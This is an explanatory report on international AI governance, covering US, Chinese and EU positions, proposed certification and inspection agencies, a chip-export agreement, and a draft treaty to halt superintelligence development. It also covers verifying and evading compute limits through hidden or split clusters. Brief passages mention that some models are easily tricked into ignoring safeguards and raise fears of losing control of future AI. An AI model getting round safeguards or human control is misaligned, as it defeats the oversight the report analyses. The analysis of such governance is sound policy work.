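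The US government rejects any international authority over AI but is increasingly willing to make its own deals. In February 2025 it refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. That September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the members of the scientific panel, with only the United States and Paraguay against.

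The agreements with China soften this position but do not reverse it. They create no body that could outvote or inspect the United States, and on the day of the Shenzhen meeting Trump said he would not allow strong regulations that sought to control and suppress the technology. He has not rejected verification in every field. In 2025 he offered to lead work on an AI system for checking compliance with the ban on biological weapons. Washington also regulates other countries' access to AI when this suits it, as with the November chip rule. Blablová gives another example, a brief period in which foreigners needed export licences to use Anthropic's models, and thinks such sudden changes make China look like the more predictable partner.

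China says it wants global governance of AI, preferably through the UN, but it puts national sovereignty first. Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the "call of the Global South" and said AI should not be a solo performance by one country, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues in the CEIAS collection that sovereignty here means state control of information, free from human-rights obligations. He thinks WAICO can be useful to China without replacing other bodies, because its members can promote Chinese approaches elsewhere.

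China also has commercial reasons to promote cooperation. The economist Alicia García Herrero notes in the same collection that Beijing hopes to make open-weight models the global default, which would weaken American companies that charge for access to closed ones. An organisation that helps poorer countries adopt AI and supports open-source development serves that aim. A government with little money may still benefit more from a model it can download and adapt than from attending another conference.

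The EU is the most willing of the three to bind itself and others. It has passed the AI Act, ratified the Council of Europe's treaty and joined the network of institutes. But the delays to the Act show that it also worries about falling behind, and its members have kept military AI out of both the Act and the treaty. The EU can supply rules and a large market, but few of the leading models come from Europe.

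Smaller states have asked for a share of the technology as much as for protection from it. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said at the Bridgetown summit that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. A ban on risky development would do little for a country that has no AI industry and needs better hospitals. Such countries may also fear that safety rules will keep a few states in control of the best systems. Guterres told the Security Council that most states had had little say in the technologies that would shape their futures.

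### Do overlapping bodies help?

Scholars use the term "regime complex" for such a collection of partly overlapping bodies, none of which is in charge of the others. Critics usually complain that it fragments authority. Governments can choose whichever forum suits them, companies may face conflicting standards, and small countries cannot afford to send experts to every meeting. The UN's advisory body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118 took part in none.

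There are also good arguments for several bodies. Writing about climate change in 2011, the political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor argued that a loose set of institutions can adapt more easily than a single comprehensive treaty, and can make progress where agreement is possible. The experience with AI provides some support for this. The American vote against the UN panel did not stop Europe from regulating companies, and the institutes could compare tests without waiting for 193 governments to define safety. Countries can also join institutions from different blocs. Kenya belongs to both the network of institutes and WAICO, and Georgia has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe's treaty.

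The existing bodies overlap most in the areas where their powers are weakest, such as holding discussions, sharing methods and training officials, so a failure by one need not be serious. But if a dangerous model never reached the European market, none of the others could take over from the EU. Membership is also incomplete, since China is outside the network of institutes, the United States is outside WAICO, and both are outside the Paris Call. The UN bodies and the direct channel include both countries but cannot require a laboratory to do anything.

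A single organisation might not fill that gap. If the United States and China both had to accept its rules, they might agree only on very weak ones, and governments that wanted stricter rules might have no alternative. Keeping the EU's law separate avoids this risk. The more serious danger is that Western and Chinese bodies will develop incompatible tests, so that each bloc distrusts the other's assurances about its models. Blablová notes that some leading Chinese models are easier than comparable Western ones to trick into ignoring their safeguards, and that WAICO could make AI safer by encouraging better testing. Such testing would help other countries more if they could repeat the tests.

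In civil aviation, other governments acted on ICAO's audit of Thailand, which suggests how separate AI bodies could strengthen one another. Safety institutes could publish test results, the European Commission could use them as grounds for investigating a model, and other large markets could adopt similar rules. Developers would then have a commercial reason to cooperate with the testers, but this would not work for military systems or for models that a laboratory did not release.

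## How would the proposed international AI agencies work?

No existing international body can order a laboratory outside its own market to stop training a dangerous model. Researchers, officials and company leaders have proposed dozens of new bodies, and a few could at least deter governments from letting such a laboratory continue. *International AI Institutions* groups the proposals by seven functions. One agency might perform several, as the IAEA does in promoting nuclear energy and inspecting nuclear plants.

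The table gives one proposal for each function. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes bodies for science, research and access. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) proposes shared norms and emergency warnings. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying countries, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes controlling who can buy advanced chips.

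| Function | Proposal | Task | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Commission on Frontier AI | Assess risks and opportunities for governments | Ho and colleagues |
| Political consensus and norms | UN declaration of principles | State what governments expect of one another | Carnegie Endowment |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | International AI Organization | Set minimum standards and certify countries that meet them | Trager and colleagues |
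| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Secure Chips Agreement | Keep advanced chips from countries that do not comply | Belfield |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | A watch for emerging dangers | Warn governments in real time | Carnegie Endowment |
| Joint research | AI Safety Project | Give researchers compute and models for safety work | Ho and colleagues |
| Distribution of benefits or access | Frontier AI Collaborative | Bring advanced AI to countries that lack it | Ho and colleagues |

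Most of these agencies would need little authority. A scientific commission can do its work whether or not anyone obeys it, and the UN created something similar in 2025. Ho and colleagues warn that companies might not share their models with the research project, and that it could draw safety researchers away from the laboratories that build those models. A warning system would alert every government to a threat such as a broken cipher, but each would still have to decide alone what to do. Only the certification and chip proposals would put real pressure on an unwilling government.

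### Certifying governments

Trager and colleagues borrow mainly from aviation, where ICAO audits governments and other governments act on the results. Their International AI Organization would certify a country's regulatory system, not its companies or models. To get a certificate, a country would have to write the international standards into its own law and show that it could enforce them.

In one version of the standards, each country would issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need one for any model whose training exceeded a threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP. They would have to describe the data, method and hardware in advance, and the model would have to be tested for risks. Companies that trained large models would also need a company licence, which would depend on their security and past conduct. Anyone who ran a data centre with more than about 1,000 AI chips would need the third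 kind, and would have to account for every chip and refuse to rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

The suggested threshold is a tenth of the one in the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 took about 20 times as much compute as the suggested threshold, so regulators would have to raise it or license a great many ordinary models. But better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

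Other countries would use their trade laws to penalize violators. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting chips and models to them. Trager and colleagues suggest that members might eventually have to adopt these bans to keep their own certificates. A government that kept trading with an offender would then risk losing access to other members' markets. This would make punishing a violator easier politically than refusing to, whereas normally punishment takes political will and each state hopes that others will do it.

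The rule would also give the organisation more authority than its modest description suggests, close to the fourth of the five levels, though in a narrow field. Its auditors would only report what they found, as at the third level. But once its board withdrew a certificate, every member would have to cut off trade, even those that had voted against the decision.

### When a country loses its certificate

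Suppose a medium-sized country has been certified for three years and has built a profitable business renting out computing power. Auditors find that its AI law is excellent, but its regulator has six employees, none of whom has visited a data centre. One centre has rented 3,000 chips to an unlicensed developer, which is training a model well above the threshold.

If the organisation followed ICAO's practice, it would probably offer help first. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there. Our imaginary government accepts the training but takes no action against the data centre because it wants the income, so the board withdraws the certificate.

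Chip makers in the member countries now have to stop deliveries to the offending country. Members also refuse its AI products, along with goods from anywhere else that contain them. For example, a carmaker in a certified country must replace any voice assistant that comes from the offending country or lose its export markets. The offending country might complain to the WTO that the ban is protectionist, but it would lose customers while it waited for a ruling.

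Whether the government gives in depends on how much of its trade the members control. Suppose lax supervision earns the country an extra $500 million a year, and it sells $4 billion of AI products abroad. The import ban would cost it more than $500 million if members buy more than 12.5% of those exports. A fairly small group of rich countries could impose a loss that large, even without the chip embargo. They could not do the same to the United States or China, whose companies have huge markets at home and whose products other countries would find hard to replace.

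The government eventually ends the contract, hires inspectors and passes another audit. This could take years, as it did in Thailand, and the unlicensed developer may have finished its model by then. If it has published the weights, restoring the certificate will not undo the release, and customs officers will struggle to tell which products contain the model. Certification would therefore be better at getting governments to supervise their industries than at containing a model that already exists.

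The certification scheme would also leave a large gap because it covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues started with civilian AI because companies do most of the leading work and because they expected military agreements to take longer. But a government could move a forbidden project into its defence ministry, where certification would not apply.

Trager and colleagues cite the Hoffman review of treaties in support of trade penalties. The review is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the success of trade treaties does not show that trade penalties make a safety treaty work better. The aviation and ozone regimes are more relevant, and they suggest that the threat of exclusion can change a government's mind. Trager and colleagues admit that a few departures might undo the arrangement. If one of the largest markets left, other members would have less reason to keep up their bans.

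### Who would control the certifier?

A small group of like-minded countries could found the organisation and admit others later, or it could begin with all UN members. Trager and colleagues lean towards an independent non-profit body, partly because the great powers disagree about AI rules. ICANN, the private organisation that runs the internet's address system, is a precedent. It operates without a treaty, although some governments have never accepted its authority.

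The board would include leading AI states, other states, technical experts and civil society groups. If the leading states had no extra influence, they might not join. They could have permanent seats or votes weighted by national income, or the board could decide by consensus, which in practice also favours the powerful. The IAEA instead reserves board seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology. A similar rule for AI would let seats pass to other countries as they caught up.

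It would be harder to decide what role companies should have. The organisation would need their expertise to write sensible standards, but they would have good reason to steer it towards rules that suited them. Two of the 12 people who wrote the proposal worked for Microsoft, which doesn't prove bias but shows how closely the industry is already involved. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, guards against capture by giving environmental, social and economic interests equal shares of the vote, so business cannot win alone. In the International Labour Organization, each country sends two delegates from government, one from employers and one from workers. It is less obvious who should counterbalance the companies in an AI organisation, because nearly everyone uses the technology and few people belong to a group that represents them as users.

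Secrecy would also make international standards harder to update. National regulators would inspect laboratories in their own countries, so foreign officials would not need to see how the best models work. But if an American company found a way to train a model with a tenth of the usual compute, the international compute threshold should fall, and explaining why would tell rivals that the method exists. After inspectors missed Iraq's weapons programme, the IAEA began to accept secret intelligence from governments, which it shows to only a few staff under strict rules. An AI organisation could do the same, or it could adopt a standard that a government recommended without explanation, though other governments might reasonably refuse to trust such a standard.

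Poorer countries could fail the audit simply because they could not afford a competent regulator. The organisation would therefore offer to monitor companies for any government that asked, and leave the penalties to that government. This would cost less than building dozens of separate agencies, but it would still need funding. The IAEA and ICAO rely mainly on dues based largely on what each member can afford. An independent non-profit could not levy such dues without its members' agreement. It could charge AI companies instead, but it would then depend on income from the industry whose regulators it was judging.

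### Inspectors for laboratories

The best-known proposal came in May 2023, when OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. Once a project passed a threshold of capability or compute, an international authority could inspect its systems, test them against safety standards, require audits and restrict releases. UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea within weeks. By March 2024, however, the Carnegie Endowment judged that the search for a single institution had faded.

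The legal scholar Simon Chesterman argued for an international AI agency in 2021. His proposal, too, was modeled on the IAEA, which encourages peaceful uses of nuclear technology while trying to prevent dangerous ones. He has since become much less hopeful. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025), who was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, sees no political appetite for anything nearly as elaborate as the IAEA. He observes that the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024 did not even mention an agency. He also doubts that the UN suits an industry led by private companies, since it often resists letting them take part directly. The General Assembly's first resolution on AI merely encouraged companies to obey the law.

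Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would write safety standards, check whether companies and data centres met them, and help countries benefit from AI. It would grow slowly, starting with national safety institutes testing new models and agreeing on methods. Governments would turn those methods into common standards at AI summits. The agency would then check whether companies had kept their promises, monitor large data centres remotely and, much later, send inspectors to see whether anyone had tampered with the chips.

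This gradual approach is one answer to the complaint that diplomacy is too slow for AI. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and it had no model agreement for full inspections until about 13 years after its founding. But 13 years may be too long to wait with AI. Even the early steps have gone worse than Belfield hoped, since the United States would not sign the declaration of the 2025 summit.

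The members would probably be the United States and its allies. Belfield thinks rivalry, Chinese anger over chip controls and Western fears of espionage would keep China out. Agreement would be easier without China, but the agency's inspectors would have no access to the laboratories that worry Washington most. If the agency copied the IAEA's constitution, a board of member states would decide most matters by majority vote, and members would pay according to their means. Its inspectors would have third-level authority, meaning they could report a dangerous project but not stop it.

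### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

Critics of the nuclear comparison often point out that inspectors can weigh plutonium but not software. Chesterman adds that nuclear technology relies on particular materials that only some countries have, while AI is a loose name for many methods that are hard to contain. Belfield accepts these points about finished models but not about the process of making them. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. Another increase of that size might be possible by 2030, but the data centre would be hard to hide and would use five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce.

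Advanced AI chips are also easier to control than some nuclear equipment. Many of the steps in making them can each be done by only one to three companies, whereas six to 59 companies make each item on the main nuclear export-control list.

However, this argument holds only while dangerous models need enormous amounts of compute. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make the plan much less attractive. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls roughly tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $10 million in four years. Inspectors might catch the first company to build a model with a dangerous ability but miss the hundredth. An agency could still be very valuable if it gave governments four years to prepare and they used the time.

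Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. When they created the IAEA, they knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Chesterman wrote in 2025 that AI posed no such threat yet and had produced no comparably visceral evidence of harm. He feared that governments would act only after an emergency. Belfield hopes tests can supply the evidence sooner. This is plausible for hacking, because a tester can show a minister a model breaking into a copy of the ministry's own network. Tests are less likely to settle whether people could lose control of a future system, because that system does not exist yet.

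Some critics say the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that most assessments consider it remarkably successful, though Iraq and North Korea showed its limits.

Another, less discussed weakness of the IAEA model is that its safeguards are meant for countries without nuclear weapons. If states copied this arrangement for AI, inspectors would examine every country except those with the leading laboratories. The nuclear powers also agree that nobody else should have the bomb. Trager and colleagues see less agreement among these powers about AI, although all of them have reason to keep dangerous open-weight models away from small groups. A referral to the Security Council would again face the veto.

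### Chips in return for compliance

Belfield would pair the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement to get countries to cooperate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows its members to export nuclear material only to countries that accept safeguards. Similarly, members of the chip agreement would sell large quantities of advanced AI chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. A country found non-compliant could buy chips again once it had fixed the problems.

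The agreement could start with very few members, because the key suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would not affect ordinary electronics, since it would cover only advanced chips, about one in 400,000. Stockpiling would give a country only temporary protection, because chips become outdated within a few years.

To prevent smuggling, manufacturers would give each chip a number and enter it in a register, which could begin with reports from just six large companies. Anyone who resold a chip would have to record the sale. If a chip disappeared, the last recorded owner would be responsible. Auditors could check a random sample instead of counting every chip. If a company had secretly sold 5% of the chips in a data centre, an auditor who looked for 60 chips chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

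The United States already restricts chip sales on its own, but mainly according to who owns the buyer and who will use the chips. Under Belfield's plan, Indonesia or Brazil could earn access to chips by regulating AI well, whoever owned the data centre. Even China could regain access this way. This is the plan's main attraction compared with present policy, though China might well still see it as an American embargo.

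Belfield concedes that many countries could find the agreement as unfair as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few suppliers would decide who could have the technology, and large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would resent any limit. The agreement would also give excluded countries more reason to smuggle chips or make their own. Poorer states would need a regulator to join, and they might not be able to afford one.

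The agency's duty to share the benefits of AI is meant to soften this, but it would mean little without money. Anne Bouverot, who led preparations for the 2025 Paris summit, called for a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. She also wanted a World AI Organization to set binding standards and rules for auditing. Such funding could give governments a reason to join besides the fear of losing their chips.

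### Several bodies instead of one

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, doubt that any single agency could do all of this. They expect a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping institutions, and try to divide the work among them. The institutions would build scientific understanding, set standards, share the benefits of AI and protect collective security. Each task would go to whichever group of countries, companies and other organisations could do it best.

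Rules for a new kind of AI model would begin with a short special report on its abilities from a scientific panel open to all countries. A cycle of six or seven years, like the IPCC's, would be far too slow. The UN General Assembly could then adopt general principles, and each government would report its own AI laws to a clearing house, perhaps at the International Telecommunication Union. The G7 countries might agree on stricter standards and check one another's compliance. Like FATF, the G7 could publish ratings of other countries, which would discourage companies from investing in those with lax rules.

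These bodies would make decisions in different ways. The General Assembly votes, while the G7 works by agreement among its seven governments. Funding would also come from many sources. For access to AI, the Carnegie Endowment suggests a partnership like Gavi, through which governments, foundations and UN agencies help poor countries buy vaccines. Countries could choose which bodies to join, so few would feel forced to give up much sovereignty. Most of the arrangement would stay within the first two levels of authority, with some inspection by other members and perhaps some pressure from investors.

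The regime complex is the easiest of the designs to start because much of it needs no treaty. Trager and colleagues hoped that governments could settle the structure of the certification body they proposed within six months of a summit. More than three years later, that body does not exist, while parts of a regime complex already do. But a regime complex also lets a country avoid any body whose rules it dislikes.

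The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2024 that if Western countries set their own standards, rival groups might copy the method and split the world further. It also doubted that Western donors could attach strict conditions to AI aid when China might supply the technology without them. The founding of WAICO in 2026 supports much of this. The Carnegie Endowment recommends that countries agree on shared principles early and include rivals where they can, but principles alone would not stop a government from accepting a better offer of aid.

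A more recent proposal, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), would put the UN at the centre of a system with clear responsibilities, representation for all countries, and enough authority to act efficiently. The conference is based in Beijing, and the contributors include people from Alibaba, Tencent and several Chinese research institutes. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, who co-wrote the certification proposal, led the work jointly with the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi, which suggests that researchers in rival countries can still agree on a good deal.

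The World Internet Conference blames export controls and "zero-sum" thinking for weakening cooperation, whereas Belfield would make export controls the main reason to cooperate. To argue for urgency, the Conference reports that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes from an OECD monitor that relies on news reports. Journalists wrote far more about AI in 2024, so some of the increase must reflect more coverage.

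The leaders of AI companies started much of this debate by calling for an inspectorate, but they no longer ask for the same thing, because some now want slower development and others want to press ahead. The Paris Call, which OpenAI signed in November 2026, is far less demanding of the company than its leaders' 2023 plan, which would have let an international authority limit what OpenAI could release.

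## Could a treaty limiting AI development be checked and enforced?

Most of the proposed agencies would supervise AI development while it continued. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose leaders argued in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of that would justify a halt.

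*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) objects that the book argues much less fully for its further claims that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe and that governments must adopt one now. The first of these claims depends heavily on whether a treaty would work, because if cautious governments complied while others cheated in secret, the least cautious developers could end up in the lead.

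### What the draft would forbid

An Executive Council would govern the treaty. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and each could veto any decision. The Council would appoint the head of a technical body, which would write the detailed rules, keep a register of chips and coordinate inspections. In an emergency the head could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

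Members would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Trager and colleagues suggested licensing models above the same level instead of banning them. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

A developer planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

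The draft measures hardware in H100s, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Anyone whose chips were together more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The owners would still own the chips and could use them remotely, much as cloud customers do.

### What 16 chips can do

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format that the draft uses as its standard. If training uses half of that capacity, 16 chips together manage

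16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

At that speed, 10²² FLOP takes 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks. Reaching 10²⁴ takes 100 times as long, about four years. Scher and colleagues give one week and two years because they assume a less precise number format, in which the chips run twice as fast.

The 16-chip rule therefore protects the ban much better than it protects the monitoring requirement. Someone with 16 chips could finish a training run that legally required permission within two weeks, without an inspector ever seeing the chips. Breaking the ban with the same chips would take so long that they would be out of date by the end. The limit on retraining existing models falls between the two, since 16 chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in just under five months.

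Larger hidden clusters are much more dangerous. The table uses the same assumptions and adds the dates by which Scher and colleagues hope every cluster of each size will have been found.

| Chips (H100s) | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for finding them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | Day 10 |
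| 100 | 2.3 days | 7.6 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | Year 2 |

A hidden cluster of 300 chips could finish a banned run in 11 weeks, about three weeks before the schedule's target date for finding it. The treaty text gives members 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 chips into monitored facilities, but the schedule allows two years just to find the smallest ones. A single banned run on 300 chips would probably not be a disaster, because the ban starts well below the scale of the largest models already in use. A cluster that stayed hidden for years would be more serious.

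### Finding the chips that already exist

The largest data centres are hard to hide because they need special power lines and cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A cluster just below that limit could therefore break the ban in two or three days. To find it, governments would need sales records, electricity data, informants and searches of suspicious buildings.

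Researchers can learn more from public information about who owns advanced AI chips than about where the chips are. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.1 million to China, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Its survey of data centres covered only large, visible sites and located about 15% of the world's total.

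Governments could do better than a research group because they can demand records and enter buildings. But they would also have to trace smuggled chips missing from those records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden clusters to be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous models come to need fewer chips. Inspectors who know where a chip is can monitor it whatever the size of its cluster. But a small hidden cluster looks like any other office or warehouse, so inspectors have far more buildings to check than when they search for a large one.

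### Following new chips and watching how they are used

New chips are easier to track because they come from a few suppliers, the same ones on which Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement relies. One of them, TSMC in Taiwan, produces nearly all the most advanced processors. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Members would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. They would also normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, which would give countries a reason to join.

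The politics would be harder than the engineering, and Koopmanschap and Barten assess only the engineering. China is building its own supply chain, so American inspectors would need access to Chinese factories. Scher and colleagues hope Taiwan would accept inspectors under a special arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

Inspectors at a monitored data centre would have to tell permitted work from banned training. They could install cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the operator's declared jobs to see whether the results matched. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together exchange much more data than chips that run a finished one. Slow cables between the chips would therefore make large training runs impractical while still allowing people to use existing models. If the inspectors still could not tell what the chips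 were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

Special hardware could eventually replace some inspectors. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", which includes chips with built-in limits on computation and chips that need a licence to keep working. These chips would prevent some violations rather than just detect them. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that controls able to resist tampering by a government would take two to five years to develop, and owners of existing chips could refuse to update them.

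### Watching researchers

Compute limits alone would not stop progress, because researchers keep finding ways to get better models from the same compute. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or cheaper to train, help developers spread training over many unmonitored sites, or improve AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

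Chip monitoring would do little to enforce this part of the treaty. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis which found that developers had worked out about half of the technical innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. The draft treaty would let anyone keep twice that capacity without inspection.

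Inspectors would also have to monitor people. Top AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical researchers, by the 2025 draft's estimate, and far fewer are essential to the most advanced work. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do the banned research and check where they work now. Each researcher's own government could oversee the interview. This would protect the researcher from mistreatment by foreign officials, but it would also make it harder to expose a banned project run by that government.

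Whistleblowers could report in secret, and treaty members would offer them and their families asylum. Scher suggests copying the US financial regulator, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Scher examines 28 ways to verify or support a research ban. Governments could start using whistleblowers, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from employees fairly easily, but many of the automated checks on chips would need much more research. In one promising check, inspectors could review the training code on big clusters for methods that were not known before the ban. Many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large models, so a secret team would want to test its ideas on a big cluster, and nearly all big clusters would be monitored.

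Making the research a crime would also discourage most people from doing it. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its former level, but calls this speculative.

Scher considers a secret data centre the hardest problem, especially once AI can do the research itself. Members of a human team might talk, but a government could run thousands of copies of an AI model with only a few trusted staff. The 2025 draft concentrates on training because models then did not seem able to speed up AI research much. In June 2026 Scher expected AI to be doing a substantial share of the research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty took effect. Inspectors would then also have to check what people were asking existing models to do, which would be much more intrusive. Scher is still unsure how easily governments could verify a research ban.

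### From a complaint to an air strike

Suppose the United States suspects that a smaller member is hiding 5,000 chips. It complains to that country's government, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is unconvincing, the United States can ask for a challenge inspection, which China must also approve. The accused government then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. These deadlines are very short for diplomacy, but 5,000 chips could complete a banned training run in less than five days.

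If the inspectors found a violation, the Council could order the country to give up its chips and call for sanctions. Members could also freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could sabotage the offending project's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. That member would have to announce its target and the conditions under which it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review the attack afterwards.

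Scher and colleagues justify such attacks as self-defence under the UN Charter, though many lawyers would reject that argument if the threat was not yet imminent. They also cite the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear plants as a precedent. After those strikes, inspectors could no longer account for Iran's uranium. An attack on a data centre might also destroy the building but leave inspectors unable to account for chips that the government had already moved.

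These threats might deter a medium-sized country, but they would be much weaker against China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. Either could veto a challenge inspection on its own territory, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention, on paper, gives members no right to refuse one. To compensate, the draft relies on American and Chinese intelligence agencies to watch each other, and the technical body would pass them everything it learned.

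A treaty needs a credible penalty to deter violations, even if they are certain to be detected. Bombing an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war, so neither government could be confident that the other would do it. The remaining penalty is a resumed race, as in Gan's model, which works only if the violation is discovered early enough.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, similarly expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless each has the technical means to stop the other. Scher and colleagues mention two such means that they left out of the draft: a switch that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, and a chip that stops working unless several governments keep renewing its licence. Either would be quicker and less violent than an air strike, but a government would be reluctant to let a rival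 turn off computers that its economy or armed forces relied on.

Leaving the treaty would also be difficult. A member would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Even then, other countries could attack it if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. Finke recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Finke also argues that governments with no acceptable way to leave are more likely to cheat. But an easy exit would give other members less time to react, so no notice period serves both aims well.

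### A pause that waits for a warning

Scher and colleagues concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign their treaty. They suggest that the two countries first set up hotlines, exchange confidential reports and notify each other of large training runs, then negotiate limits. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps.

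A conditional treaty would also require less at the start. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that governments regulate large training runs immediately but order a pause only if national AI safety institutes judge the risk unacceptable. Developers above a compute threshold would have to let the institutes examine their models during training and accept audits of their security and management. Cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used. Each developer's own government would have to enforce any pause. Ideally, the rules would cover military models as well as civilian ones.

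Governments could sign this treaty without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is, because they would only need to agree on what evidence would justify a pause. But good evidence is hard to get. Britain's institute has said its tests cannot certify that a system is safe. The researcher Luca Righetti suggests designing tests that would convince politicians, such as a controlled trial of whether an AI system helps amateurs make a biological weapon. Scholefield and colleagues don't explain what would happen if the American and Chinese testers disagreed.

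Scher and colleagues argue against waiting for a clear warning because the dangerous model would already exist by then. Governments would have to control everyone's use of it as well as further training, and more chips would have spread in the meantime. This objection is strong if the first clear warning might come from a model that nobody can contain. If less capable models give useful warnings first, a conditional treaty could work, and much of the necessary machinery would be ready when those warnings came.

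### Ways around the limits

Better algorithms are the most serious threat to any compute limit. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. To keep the same protection, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year, two after the next, and less than one after the third. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the training limit whenever a new model matches an older one with less compute. That would keep the rule up to date, but inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters, which are the hardest to find.

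The research ban is meant to slow this decline. If it cut research effort to a tenth and progress slowed in proportion, a threefold fall would take ten years instead of one. However, progress may come in jumps, and a secret team might need only one. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, provided about two years' worth of progress by itself.

A developer could also divide a large cluster into many small ones, for example by putting 1,000 chips in 63 apartments, with no more than 16 in each. This would be illegal because the draft treats chips that work on the same job as one cluster, wherever they are. The draft also limits the total memory of unmonitored chips, which makes it harder to train a large model this way. But inspectors would still have to discover that the chips were working together, probably through sales records or one of the many people involved.

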